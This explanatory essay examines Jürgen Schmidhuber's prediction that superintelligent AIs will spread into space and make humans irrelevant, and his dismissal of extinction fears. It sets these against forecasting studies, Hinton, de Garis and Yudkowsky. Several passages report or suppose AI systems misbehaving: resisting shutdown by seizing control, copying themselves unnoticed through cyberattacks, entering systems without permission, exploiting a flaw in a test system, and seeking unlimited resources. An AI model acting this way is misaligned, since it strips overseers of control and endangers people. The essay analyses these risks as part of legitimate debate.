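# Why Jürgen Schmidhuber predicts human irrelevance but dismisses warnings of AI extinction

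## What Schmidhuber predicts and what he dismisses

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped to found modern artificial intelligence (AI). A neural network is a program that learns from examples by strengthening some of its connections and weakening others, roughly as a brain does. Since well before ChatGPT, Schmidhuber has predicted that AIs will become far more intelligent than humans, spread from Earth through the solar system and the galaxy, and make nearly all the important decisions there. He expects humans to play no big role. He has also told audiences for years that they have little to fear from AI and should worry more about hydrogen bombs and each other.

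Many other researchers also expect machines to overtake people, and the prospect frightens a good number of them. They warn that AI could kill everyone, or leave humanity alive with no say over its own future. Schmidhuber's forecast is at least as sweeping, but his tone is cheerful.

### Career and aims

Schmidhuber comes from Munich and did his most important early work at the city's Technical University. He has directed the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research (IDSIA) in Lugano, Switzerland, since 1995, according to The Nomad Magazine's profile *Jürgen Schmidhuber*.

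In November 2024, at an event held by the Spanish bank BBVA, Schmidhuber described how he chose his field (Schmidhuber, 2024, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*). He said that as a teenager in the 1970s he wanted to be a physicist like Einstein. Then he decided that he was not very smart, but perhaps just smart enough to build an artificial scientist smarter than himself, which would solve the mysteries of the universe while he retired. His mother told him he was crazy, and in the 1980s his fellow students did too. *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), his speaker biography for an ICLR workshop in April 2026, gives the same goal and dates it to the age of 15. In an April 2017 interview, Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he explained the goal's appeal by saying that whoever builds an AI worthy of the name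 has also solved all the other problems, because the AI can then work on them.

His group is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that can retain information across a long sequence, such as the start of a sentence when it reaches the end. The idea comes from the 1991 diploma thesis of his student Sepp Hochreiter, who worked out mathematically why networks with many layers were failing to learn. The journal paper followed in 1997, but for more than a decade computers were too slow to make much use of it. LSTM later improved speech recognition on over two billion Android phones, according to ICLR. Schmidhuber also traces the G, the P and the T of ChatGPT to work his laboratory did around 1990 and 1991. Credit for inventions is contentious in this field. When the technology outlet Jazzyear raised the online controversy around him, he quoted Elvis Presley's remark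 that truth is like the sun.

His 1987 diploma thesis concerned recursive self-improvement, in which a program improves its way of learning, then improves the way it makes those improvements, and so on. In a technical note of September 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) says the thesis contained the first concrete algorithms of this kind. He wrote it when computing cost about a hundred million times more than it does now. He signed the note from IDSIA and from the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, which he had joined as director of its AI initiative. On 24 September, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in *The Next Frontier* (2026) that he would also become its Chief Scientific Advisor, keeping his existing positions, and would help guide its new laboratory for recursive self-improvement. So he is helping to build the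 machines whose rise he forecasts. That gives him an interest in keeping the public calm, although his ambition to build them predates all these posts by decades.

### The prediction of irrelevance

At a WIRED event in 2016, Schmidhuber predicted that the expansion would start with robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. He said humans would not play a big role in what followed, "but that's ok". This is a prediction of human irrelevance, in which what humans want or do makes no difference to the main course of events. It assumes there will be superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

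The fullest version of the prediction in Schmidhuber's own words comes from his BBVA talk of 21 November 2024. He said that in the near future AI would serve human interests, above all in medicine, where neural networks already help doctors find tumours and heart disease. Turning to the long run, he said that some AIs set their own goals, as babies and scientists do, and that AIs without that freedom will never become as smart as those that have it. He predicted that the AIs that set their own goals would go into space, where most of the matter and energy is, in a way that "humans won't be able to follow". He compared the present moment with the origin of life some 3.5 billion years ago and said that it would "transcend civilization and humankind as we know it". Near the end, an audience member asked how he would like to be remembered. He replied that in the not so distant future almost all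 intelligence, and almost all memory of the past, would be outside human brains, so the question was really for the historians among the AIs, and he guessed that he would be a tiny puzzle piece to them.

He has maintained this view in 2026. He gave a lecture on "Modern AI and the Future of the Universe" at a communications festival in Rovinj, Croatia, on 9 May. According to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT, Jürgen Schmidhuber is already talking about* (2026), he told the audience that humanity may be the beginning of the evolution of intelligence, not its last stage.

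Two months later Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast, read Schmidhuber a quotation from Bloomberg, which Kantrowitz dated to 2018. In it, Schmidhuber said that anyone who stays human for nostalgic reasons "will not be a major decision maker". According to the transcript in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), Schmidhuber had not changed his mind, and he argued that even merging with machines would not preserve human influence.

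Schmidhuber explains this with a thought experiment about uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer. Nobody can do this for humans yet, but he sees no physical law against it. In his scenario, an uploaded person can have a million eyes, some of them on satellites, and a brain ten billion times larger, and soon retains little of the original human. The expanded minds ignore anyone who declines to upload and keeps two eyes and a small brain. Even the expanded minds must compete with AIs that were never human and carry no "evolutionary ballast". He summarizes the choice as "either you are nostalgic and remain irrelevant" or you join a society made up mostly of AIs. When Kantrowitz asked whether he would upload himself, Schmidhuber said he had not given it much thought, since his present self would make no difference either way.

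Schmidhuber still expects the same outcome, but his timetable has become less definite. He gave Kantrowitz no date, only a "not so distant future" that he hopes to live to see. In that interview, which StationLM transcribes, he said the turning point will be a robot just capable enough to operate all the machines that already exist, because such robots could then build more of their own kind, perhaps first on Mercury. But robots lag behind computing, which has become about a million times cheaper in thirty years, while walking robots have improved by "maybe a factor of three". In his September note, Schmidhuber likewise says that self-improving software has become practical but that full self-improvement will also need hardware that improves itself.

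### The warnings he answers

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and other prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt in AI development. SRF's *KI-Pionier warnt vor KI* reports that nothing came of the demand. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would come about.

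Fritz Espenlaub, who presents a podcast on AI for the German broadcaster ARD, gave the usual explanation of how AI could wipe out humanity in Watson's *Wird die KI bald die Menschheit auslöschen?* in September 2026. An AI that programs well enough can build a better AI, which builds a better one still, until people no longer understand what is going on. An AI that plans far ahead then works out that distrustful humans might switch it off before it finishes its task, so it takes control and, in the extreme case, eliminates humanity. Espenlaub called the scenario pure speculation for the time being, but said that clever people take it very seriously.

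That is a story of extinction, the death of all humans with no human descendants. Other warnings concern different outcomes, and Schmidhuber's reassurances don't apply equally to all of them. One such outcome is disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future, which could happen without anyone dying. For example, governments might hand their courts, budgets and armies to AI systems for efficiency, and voters might find a generation later that they cannot take any of it back. Disempowerment is also not quite the same as irrelevance. If people went on governing Earth as they pleased while AIs filled the galaxy, they would count for almost nothing in the larger history but would not necessarily be disempowered.

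Loss of control means that AIs act on their own goals in ways that humans can no longer stop or correct. In January 2026, Bengio gave SRF the example of an AI that uses cyberattacks to copy itself, unnoticed, onto many computers. People would then have lost control of it, because the internet has no off switch. Misuse means that a person uses an AI to do harm and the AI does what its user wants, as when a terrorist designs a virus with its help. Both loss of control and misuse could lead to extinction, or to harm far short of it.

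By late summer 2026, people warning of AI extinction could cite recent incidents. Anthropic had admitted that its models entered outside organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI had disclosed that one of its systems hacked a programming platform on its own initiative. Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Sicherheitsvorfällen* (2026), a radio news item of 3 August, reported these admissions alongside the demands of Pause AI, an international movement that wants to suspend the training of powerful systems until someone proves that they can operate under democratic control. The head of its German branch, a computer scientist named Schmidt, argued that things look bad for humanity once any species or technology is smarter and more powerful than all humans. Schmidhuber also expects machines to surpass people in intelligence and power, but he does not draw the same conclusion.

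The incidents show that AI systems can cross boundaries their makers meant to enforce. But they fall far short of Espenlaub's final step, and Espenlaub himself thought that hacking and bioterrorism might be more urgent dangers. Bengio's position is also mixed. In May 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could cause human extinction within ten years. Yet in January he had told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution, which he had founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop. Bengio's optimism therefore depends on a solution that still has to be developed, while Schmidhuber's calm does not.

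### The dismissal of the fears

The Guardian published an interview with Schmidhuber on 7 May 2023, after the open letter and three weeks before the one-sentence statement. He said that the rise of AI was inevitable and that fears about it were misplaced.

At the BBVA event eighteen months later, a man named David said that some people feared AI might become self-aware and that humans could lose control of it, and he asked for reassurance. "I don't have exactly a reassuring message", Schmidhuber replied, "but I don't think there's much reason to worry about that." He then talked for nearly seven minutes about self-awareness. He explained that a robot that learns to predict the results of its own actions must form some internal representation of itself, because the robot is the one thing always present in its experience. When it uses that representation to plan, it is thinking about itself.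 He said his laboratory has had simple machines of this sort since 1991, so self-aware AI is neither new nor alarming.

David had also asked whether people could stop a machine far more capable than they are, and Schmidhuber never came back to that question. Whether a small robot of 1991 had a concept of itself has no bearing on it. The answer is his most candid on the subject and also his least complete. He declined to reassure David but advised against worry, and the reason he gave covers only the question about consciousness. A few minutes later Elena, another audience member, asked when AI would surpass humans in many fields at once and what the consequences might be. He told her that an AI superior at basically everything was nothing to worry about, because it "can still take months, if not years".

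He had made almost the same joke thirteen years earlier. In 2011 an interviewer was emailing AI researchers questions about risk and posting their replies online. Asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, Schmidhuber replied, "Low for the next few months," according to *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. He also gave a high probability, over the next few decades, that an AI of roughly human level could rewrite itself into a vastly superhuman one within hours or days, mostly because some of his own work seemed to be almost there. Together the replies are not very reassuring, because his low estimate covered only a period when no such AI would exist, and he gave no estimate of the extinction risk once one did.

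Schmidhuber emphasized his reasons more in later years. In a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, he argued that superintelligent AIs would be interested mostly in one another, and compared their attitude to humans with ours to ants. Around 2018, when he was also chief scientist of the start-up NNAISENSE, he repeated that machines would become smarter than people and that nobody needed to fear them, as reported in Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence*. By 2024 he was adding two arguments about the present day: that nuclear weapons are far more destructive than any AI weapon in sight, and that companies make money only from AI that their customers like.

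He returned to the topic with Tim Scarfe, host of Machine Learning Street Talk, in an interview that getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025) dates to 16 January 2025. The show notes for his appearances there, which VoiceRank reproduces, have an entry on "the obsession with AI existential risk", followed by commercial pressure for friendly AIs and a comparison of AI with hydrogen bombs. Existential risk usually means dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the word "obsession" suggests that the interest in them is excessive.

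Extinction comes up less in his 2026 talks. Media Marketing reports him saying in his Rovinj lecture that AI does not necessarily mean the end of humanity. This is a weaker assurance than the one in the Guardian, but the wording is the Media Marketing reporter's. Kantrowitz did not ask him about extinction. Over fifteen years, his prediction has hardly changed, while his reassurance has grown from a quip about the next few months into a collection of arguments.

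### The risks he grants

Schmidhuber concedes that AI has dangers, especially misuse. When Esther asked him at the BBVA event how people could prevent malicious uses of AI, he answered that they cannot, because there is no "us", only eight billion people with different opinions, some of whom are fighting each other. He said both sides in the war in Ukraine were using drones with AI to find and kill enemies, and would not stop because for them it was a matter of life and death. He called drones that pick a single face out of a crowd "worrisome in many, many ways". He also saw no way to stop the arms race between the great powers. But he disputes how the dangers are ranked, and places AI weapons well below the hydrogen bomb.

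He also acknowledges smaller, more familiar faults. Some programs for detecting skin cancer failed on dark skin because their developers had trained them only on images of fair skin, an error he considers easy to correct with more data. He told Kantrowitz that having to connect one's AI to the internet is "always a worrisome thing", while arguing for AI that runs on a person's own computer.

Schmidhuber's plainest admissions about loss of control are his oldest. In the 2011 *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, the interviewer asked how AI compared with other threats to human existence, such as advanced nanotechnology. He guessed that "AI risks are less predictable" and did not rank them lower, though he now ranks them below the bomb. He added that attempts to make sure all AIs would be provably friendly "seem doomed", and that many AIs would have goals partly in conflict with human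 ones. When David asked him about loss of control in 2024, he mentioned neither point.

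## Whether the two claims contradict each other

Schmidhuber's critics think that his forecast amounts to a prediction of human extinction, whatever he says to the contrary. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AIs will become far more capable than humans.
2. The more capable party ends up in control.
3. Losing control to AIs is fatal to humans before long.
4. So if Schmidhuber's forecast comes true, humans will go extinct.

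Anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. Schmidhuber fully accepts that AIs will become more capable. He told The Hindu in a Berlin interview, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), that he would be very surprised if no AI were smarter than people within a few decades. He is more guarded about control. He expects AIs to make nearly all the important decisions in the galaxy, yet he told the newspaper that they "won't really rule us", since they will move away to where the resources are. The interviewer then asked whether humans could die out as the Neanderthals did. Schmidhuber said no, and pointed out that people are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them, and that there are still lots of frogs.

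The two claims are consistent if AIs can run nearly everything and still leave humans alive. Schmidhuber agrees with his opponents on much else. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises the case made by five of them in four points: capability does not stop at the human level; self-improvement could compress years of research into weeks; today's methods for making an AI do what its owners intend will not work on a system that can hide, hack and bargain; and the laboratories know all this but keep going because a rival might get there first. Schmidhuber, who works on self-improvement himself, also sees no way to stop the race or to make every AI friendly. He and his opponents disagree mainly about what AIs would do to humans who could no longer control them.

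The critics' argument also fails to show a contradiction, because it concludes that humans will go extinct, while Schmidhuber's second claim is advice not to worry. A person could expect extinction and still give that advice, perhaps because extinction is far off, would not be bad, cannot be prevented, or is less urgent than something else. Schmidhuber has said things that support each of these reasons, as well as the view that AIs will be indifferent to humans.

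### Five ways to reconcile the claims

Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will be indifferent to humans is his only direct answer to the critics' argument that losing control of AI would be fatal. He told The Hindu that people should fear those who want the same things they do and have to fight them for it. He said AIs will be interested in other AIs, as frogs are in other frogs. An AI that has no interest in humans has no motive to kill them. But in the same answer he conceded that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some that nobody knew existed. He then called films in which machines fight people silly, and never explained why AIs would not wipe out humanity by accident. His own examples show that only some species survive the indifference of a smarter one.

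He has also suggested that the outcome is good. When Jazzyear asked in 2024 what kind of world children born after 2020 would face, he said it "will be awesome", because AI was already making human lives longer, healthier and easier. That supports optimism about the next few decades, while humans are still the ones who benefit. He expresses awe about the long run. In his BBVA talk, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber’s*, he called it "a privilege to witness the beginnings" of the coming change.

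Schmidhuber went further in the 2011 *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he asked which values are "good" and answered that the survivors will define this in hindsight, since only survivors promote their values. If the survivors were AIs, they would presumably approve of the outcome. But people deciding today whether to worry can judge only by their own values, and his remark gives them no reason to abandon those. It also does not settle whether a future without human power would be bad by human standards.

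The same interview contains his best argument that nobody can stop the process. He expects that someone will sooner or later post a recipe for self-improving AI that lets any user plug in any goal. Many users will then do so, and many of their goals will conflict with those of other humans. He may well be right, and if so, some warnings are pointless. But that would not make the AIs harmless, just as a large asteroid heading for Earth would not be safe because nobody could deflect it.

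This argument even weakens the one about indifference, because AIs whose goals conflict with human ones might have a reason to get people out of the way. People can also respond to a process they cannot stop, as they do when they leave town before a hurricane. A reader who commented below the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* agreed with Schmidhuber about the recipe and was shocked that he had not drawn the seemingly obvious conclusion that whoever finds it should not publish it. The resulting delay would have some value even if AIs of every sort eventually arrived.

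Schmidhuber claims that other dangers are larger than AI. In The Hindu, he put it as "the worst enemy of a man is another man", and he later supported the claim with the comparison to hydrogen bombs. Even if his ranking is correct, the risk from AI could still be large enough to require precautions. The ranking also covers only the weapons and AIs that exist now, while the critics are worried about AIs that do not exist yet.

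Schmidhuber's own early dates weaken the remaining defence, that nobody needs to worry about a danger that has not arrived. This is the serious idea behind his quips about "the next few months" and "months, if not years". In the magazine feature *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023), he described a pattern he had found in 2014. Dividing the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang by four gives about 3.5 billion, roughly the age of life on Earth. Dividing by four again gives 900 million years, when animal-like life appeared, and further divisions land near the first mammals, primates, stone tools and the control of fire. The series converges around 2040, at a point he calls Omega. He expected cheap AIs with the power of a human brain by about 2030, and said that after Omega "maybe it's just human-dominated history that will end".

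The pattern is weak evidence, because anyone searching billions of years for milestones will find some near any set of dates. But it shows how soon he thought the change might come. Omega was 17 years after that interview, though he has since become vaguer about the date.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

The defence from distance also depends on how long a period one considers. Suppose that AI has the same probability *h* of wiping out humanity in every year. Humanity then has a probability of 1 − *h* of surviving one year, and (1 − *h*)ⁿ of surviving *n* years in a row. The total risk over *n* years is whatever remains:

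total risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

At a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, the total risk is about 1% over 10 years, 9.5% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. Adding up the yearly risks would give 100% over 1,000 years, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then.

The formula also shows how little Schmidhuber ruled out in 2011 when he called the risk of being wiped out "Low for the next few months". A yearly risk of 0.1% comes to one in 4,000 over three months, which is low. A yearly risk of 10% comes to 2.6% over three months, which some people might still call low, but to 65% over ten years. His answer is therefore consistent with optimism, but also with believing that AI would probably kill everyone within the decade.

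A constant yearly risk is a simplification. The real risk was close to zero in 2011 and might rise steeply once superintelligence exists, then fall if the AIs left or people learned to build safe ones. When the risk varies, one finds the overall chance of survival by multiplying each year's chance together instead of raising a single yearly chance to a power. A dangerous decade can then add more to the total risk than several centuries of low risk.

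### What sceptics and worried forecasters expect

The best evidence on how time horizons affect this dispute comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes their experiment, held in spring 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and two were experts in the field. The other eleven were worried AI safety researchers and generalists, whom the organizers found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

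The project lasted eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other camp. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. The participants also argued on an online forum, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. They came to understand one another quite well, but their views hardly changed. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and half of those who lowered their forecasts cited governments' response as the reason.

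Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either the death of all humans or a collapse of civilization that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but have no power would not count. The researchers therefore also asked about a broader group of bad outcomes, which added the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

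| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of the broader bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| The same, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| The same, at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

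(The medians for the three periods need not add up to the median for the whole millennium.)

The two camps nearly agree over 1,000 years, at 30% and 40%, but these estimates cover a broader set of outcomes than existential catastrophe. The broader definition accounts for more of the narrowing than the longer period does. The worried group's figure for existential catastrophe by 2100 is more than 160 times the sceptics', while its figure for the broader outcomes by the same date is less than five times as high as theirs. Extending the period to 1,000 years closes most of the remaining gap.

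The sceptics' forecast of 7.6% by 2100 works out at about 0.1% a year, the rate in the example above. The worried group's 35% works out at nearly 0.6% a year until 2100, but its annual risk falls to almost nothing after 2200. That group seems to expect humanity either to meet disaster soon or to survive, while the sceptics think there is plenty of time for things to go wrong later.

Schmidhuber fits neither camp. He expects human-dominated history to end around 2040, close to the worried group's date of 2045 for AI displacing humans. He is calm like the sceptics, but their calm rests partly on a date four centuries later, and three of the eleven answered "never". Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics expected displacement to come long after that, because some important tasks would still need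 humans and physical skills would take longer to develop. Schmidhuber also thinks robots are lagging, but he expects a much shorter delay.

However, the word "displacement" is ambiguous. One reader commenting on Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, asked whether the term would include people who defer to AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests. Some participants, like Schmidhuber, did not regard displacement as necessarily bad. But the sceptics were less dismissive of the risk than he is. Many of them considered their own low estimates worryingly high, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

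The two groups also reasoned differently from history. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that on most continents, many large mammals died out when humans arrived. Those mammals are a less comforting comparison than Schmidhuber's frogs, but neither example shows which of these animals humans would resemble in a world of AIs.

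Most of the questions that the 22 participants worked on will have answers by 2030. The sceptics' reliance on slow change already looks weaker. In the 2022 tournament from which the organizers recruited them, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*.

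In 2026 the institute put related questions to a different panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier. Among these, both groups now expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters had raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters also expected artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work at a reasonable cost, slightly earlier than the experts did, in 2047 rather than 2050.

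A second survey, conducted in May and June and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked experts about catastrophes in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI advances slowly and 10% if it advances rapidly, meaning that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts attributed about 30% of the total risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI in the slow scenario and about two-thirds in the rapid one. Schmidhuber's ranking of other dangers ahead of AI therefore agrees with expert opinion if progress is slow. It is furthest from expert opinion if progress is rapid, the scenario that resembles his forecast, although he does not expect capable robots by any fixed date. These figures are opinions, and the experts had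 no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

### Two people who share the forecast and warn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, also expects machines to overtake people. On the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire asked him whether the chance that AI would kill all humans, potentially within a decade, was above 10%. He said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knew how to estimate it, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a figure as low as 1%, NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports. His time horizon has shrunk from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps 10 or fewer, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026).

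A month later, Hinton gave the Guardian a range of 10% to 20% for the coming decades. The two figures do not quite match, since a 10% risk over one decade, continued at the same rate, would grow to 27% over three, but Hinton does not offer them as calculations. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained that the number had no basis in science, Hinton replied that he was trying to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of turning over, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. He had earlier told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess", according to International Business Times. The lack of a sound method also counts against Schmidhuber's confidence, because nobody can know that the risk is small without being able to estimate it.

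Hinton, like Schmidhuber, can imagine humans surviving without being in control. In December 2025 he suggested that the future relationship should be that of a mother and her babies, with humans as the babies. Zhao (2025) reports his idea that an AI with deeply embedded maternal instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most human mothers would not choose to switch theirs off. The two disagree about what would keep people safe. Schmidhuber expects people to be safe because superintelligent AIs will not care much about them. In the mother analogy, however, indifference could endanger the baby even without hostility. Hinton thinks people will be safe only if the AIs care about them, and that someone has to work out how to build them that way.

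Hugo de Garis, a former computer science professor who worked on artificial brains, has a vision even closer to Schmidhuber's. In an interview summarized in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), he says that future computers could support minds trillions of trillions of times more capable than human ones. He calls these minds "artilects" (artificial intellects) and doubts that people could control them for long. He expects an "Artilect War" over whether to build them. The Cosmists want artilects to carry intelligence into the universe, while the Terrans oppose building them because they might eliminate or marginalize humanity. De Garis admires the Cosmists' goal but recognizes the danger, and says he is torn.

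Schmidhuber's forecast would please a Cosmist, but it doesn't account for the Terrans. De Garis assumes that people who believe a project may kill their children will fight to prevent it. So far, the Terrans' real-life counterparts have mostly written open letters and joined protest groups, and a world war over AI remains speculation. But if de Garis were right, people would be fighting each other over AI, so Schmidhuber's claim that man is man's worst enemy would no longer be a reason to worry less about it.

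## The outcome in which AIs leave Earth for space

Schmidhuber's most detailed argument against fearing AIs is that most of what they will want is beyond Earth. He made it in March 2015, when Reddit users asked him about the threat from superintelligence. According to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he guessed that there is "no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans", but hoped that humans and AIs would have few conflicting goals. He argued that people live in a thin film around one planet, full of oxygen that makes robots rust, while the rest of the solar system suits machines better. "Why should advanced robots care much for our puny territory", he asked, and called himself an optimist.

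Schmidhuber's reasoning starts from AIs that set their own goals and keep improving. Their main constraint is a shortage of computing power, which he told Der Spiegel (2026) is one of only two limits on self-improvement, along with the speed of light. More computers require more matter and energy, almost all of which is in space. He therefore expects AIs to build there and then have little reason to fight anyone for Earth. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture*, he said that most AIs will have to go where the resources are, and that those that don't "won't have an impact".

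Schmidhuber told a United Nations summit on AI that he expects the expansion to start this century, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). In a 2016 talk, he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories for 2050, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. He estimated in that talk that colonizing the galaxy would take a few million years. A year later, in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he estimated only a few hundred thousand years, which is close to the minimum because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. He suggested that AIs would travel as radio signals, although a slower craft must first carry a receiver to each destination. His estimate for colonizing the rest of the universe has grown from billions of years to tens of billions.

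Schmidhuber often speaks of AIs filling the whole visible universe, but they could reach only a small part of it, because the universe is expanding ever faster and carrying distant galaxies out of reach. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that probes leaving now at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion of the roughly 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe. The error hardly matters to humans, whose fate would depend on the first few decades.

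### How little of the Sun's light Earth gets

The sum behind Schmidhuber's argument is easy to check. Earth catches sunlight over a disc with its own radius *R*. By the time the light has travelled the distance *d* from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth's share is the disc divided by the sphere:

share = π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and orbits 149.6 million km from the Sun, so it receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Schmidhuber usually says "less than a billionth", which is correct. AIs that collected all the other sunlight would have over two billion times as much as Earth receives.

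The figures for matter are less one-sided. Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets and some 2,500 times that of the whole asteroid belt, so anyone looking for metal might well come here. But lifting metal out of Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules per kilogram, compared with about nine for Mercury by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures.

The essay *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years and is only eight light-minutes from Earth. AIs seeking resources could therefore leave Earth and still stay near it for a very long time.

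### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the best-known people warning of human extinction from AI. In 2024 he disputed the claim that AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is large. Schmidhuber makes the same claim, though Yudkowsky did not mention him and was answering accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

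Yudkowsky accepts the calculation. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. Leaving a hole for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy. He compares the AIs to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77.18. Arnault would not miss $77, but he does not send it to everyone who would like it, because being rich does not by itself make him want to.

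Some people hope humans could buy their sunlight by trading with the AIs. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, each country gets the same food in less time, 25 hours for Freedonia and 45 for Sylvania.

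That shows that trading is better for Freedonia than leaving Sylvania alone, but not that it is better than seizing Sylvania's land, or that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and many were sent to glue factories. Humans could pay for their sunlight only if they produced more with it, by the AIs' standards, than the AIs could, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they did.

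Yudkowsky gives several reasons why an AI with nearly all the Sun's energy might still want the rest. The simplest is that a company whose AI was content to sit in the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that training AIs on hard problems makes them persistent, and cites o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. o1 found a flaw in the test system, used it to start the program, and made the program output the text. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work, since that could take the least effort.

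The o1 episode is weaker evidence than he suggests. The model persisted at a task that had an end, and an AI can do that without wanting unlimited resources. His argument about numbers is better. Earth is in danger if even one sufficiently powerful AI wants unlimited resources, however modest the others are. Armstrong and Sandberg argue similarly that a civilization will probably spread if any group within it wants to and can, because restraint prevents this only if every group shares it or someone enforces it.

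Schmidhuber cannot easily reply that AIs will be satisfied with less, because his forecast depends on AIs wanting more; otherwise they would have no need of the asteroid belt. The people who warn of extinction also assume that AIs will want more. According to Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2015 that a very intelligent AI would probably seek more resources because they would help it reach its goal, whatever that was. He credited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with this point and added that it could cause problems for the humans who lose those resources.

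### What the AIs would have to value

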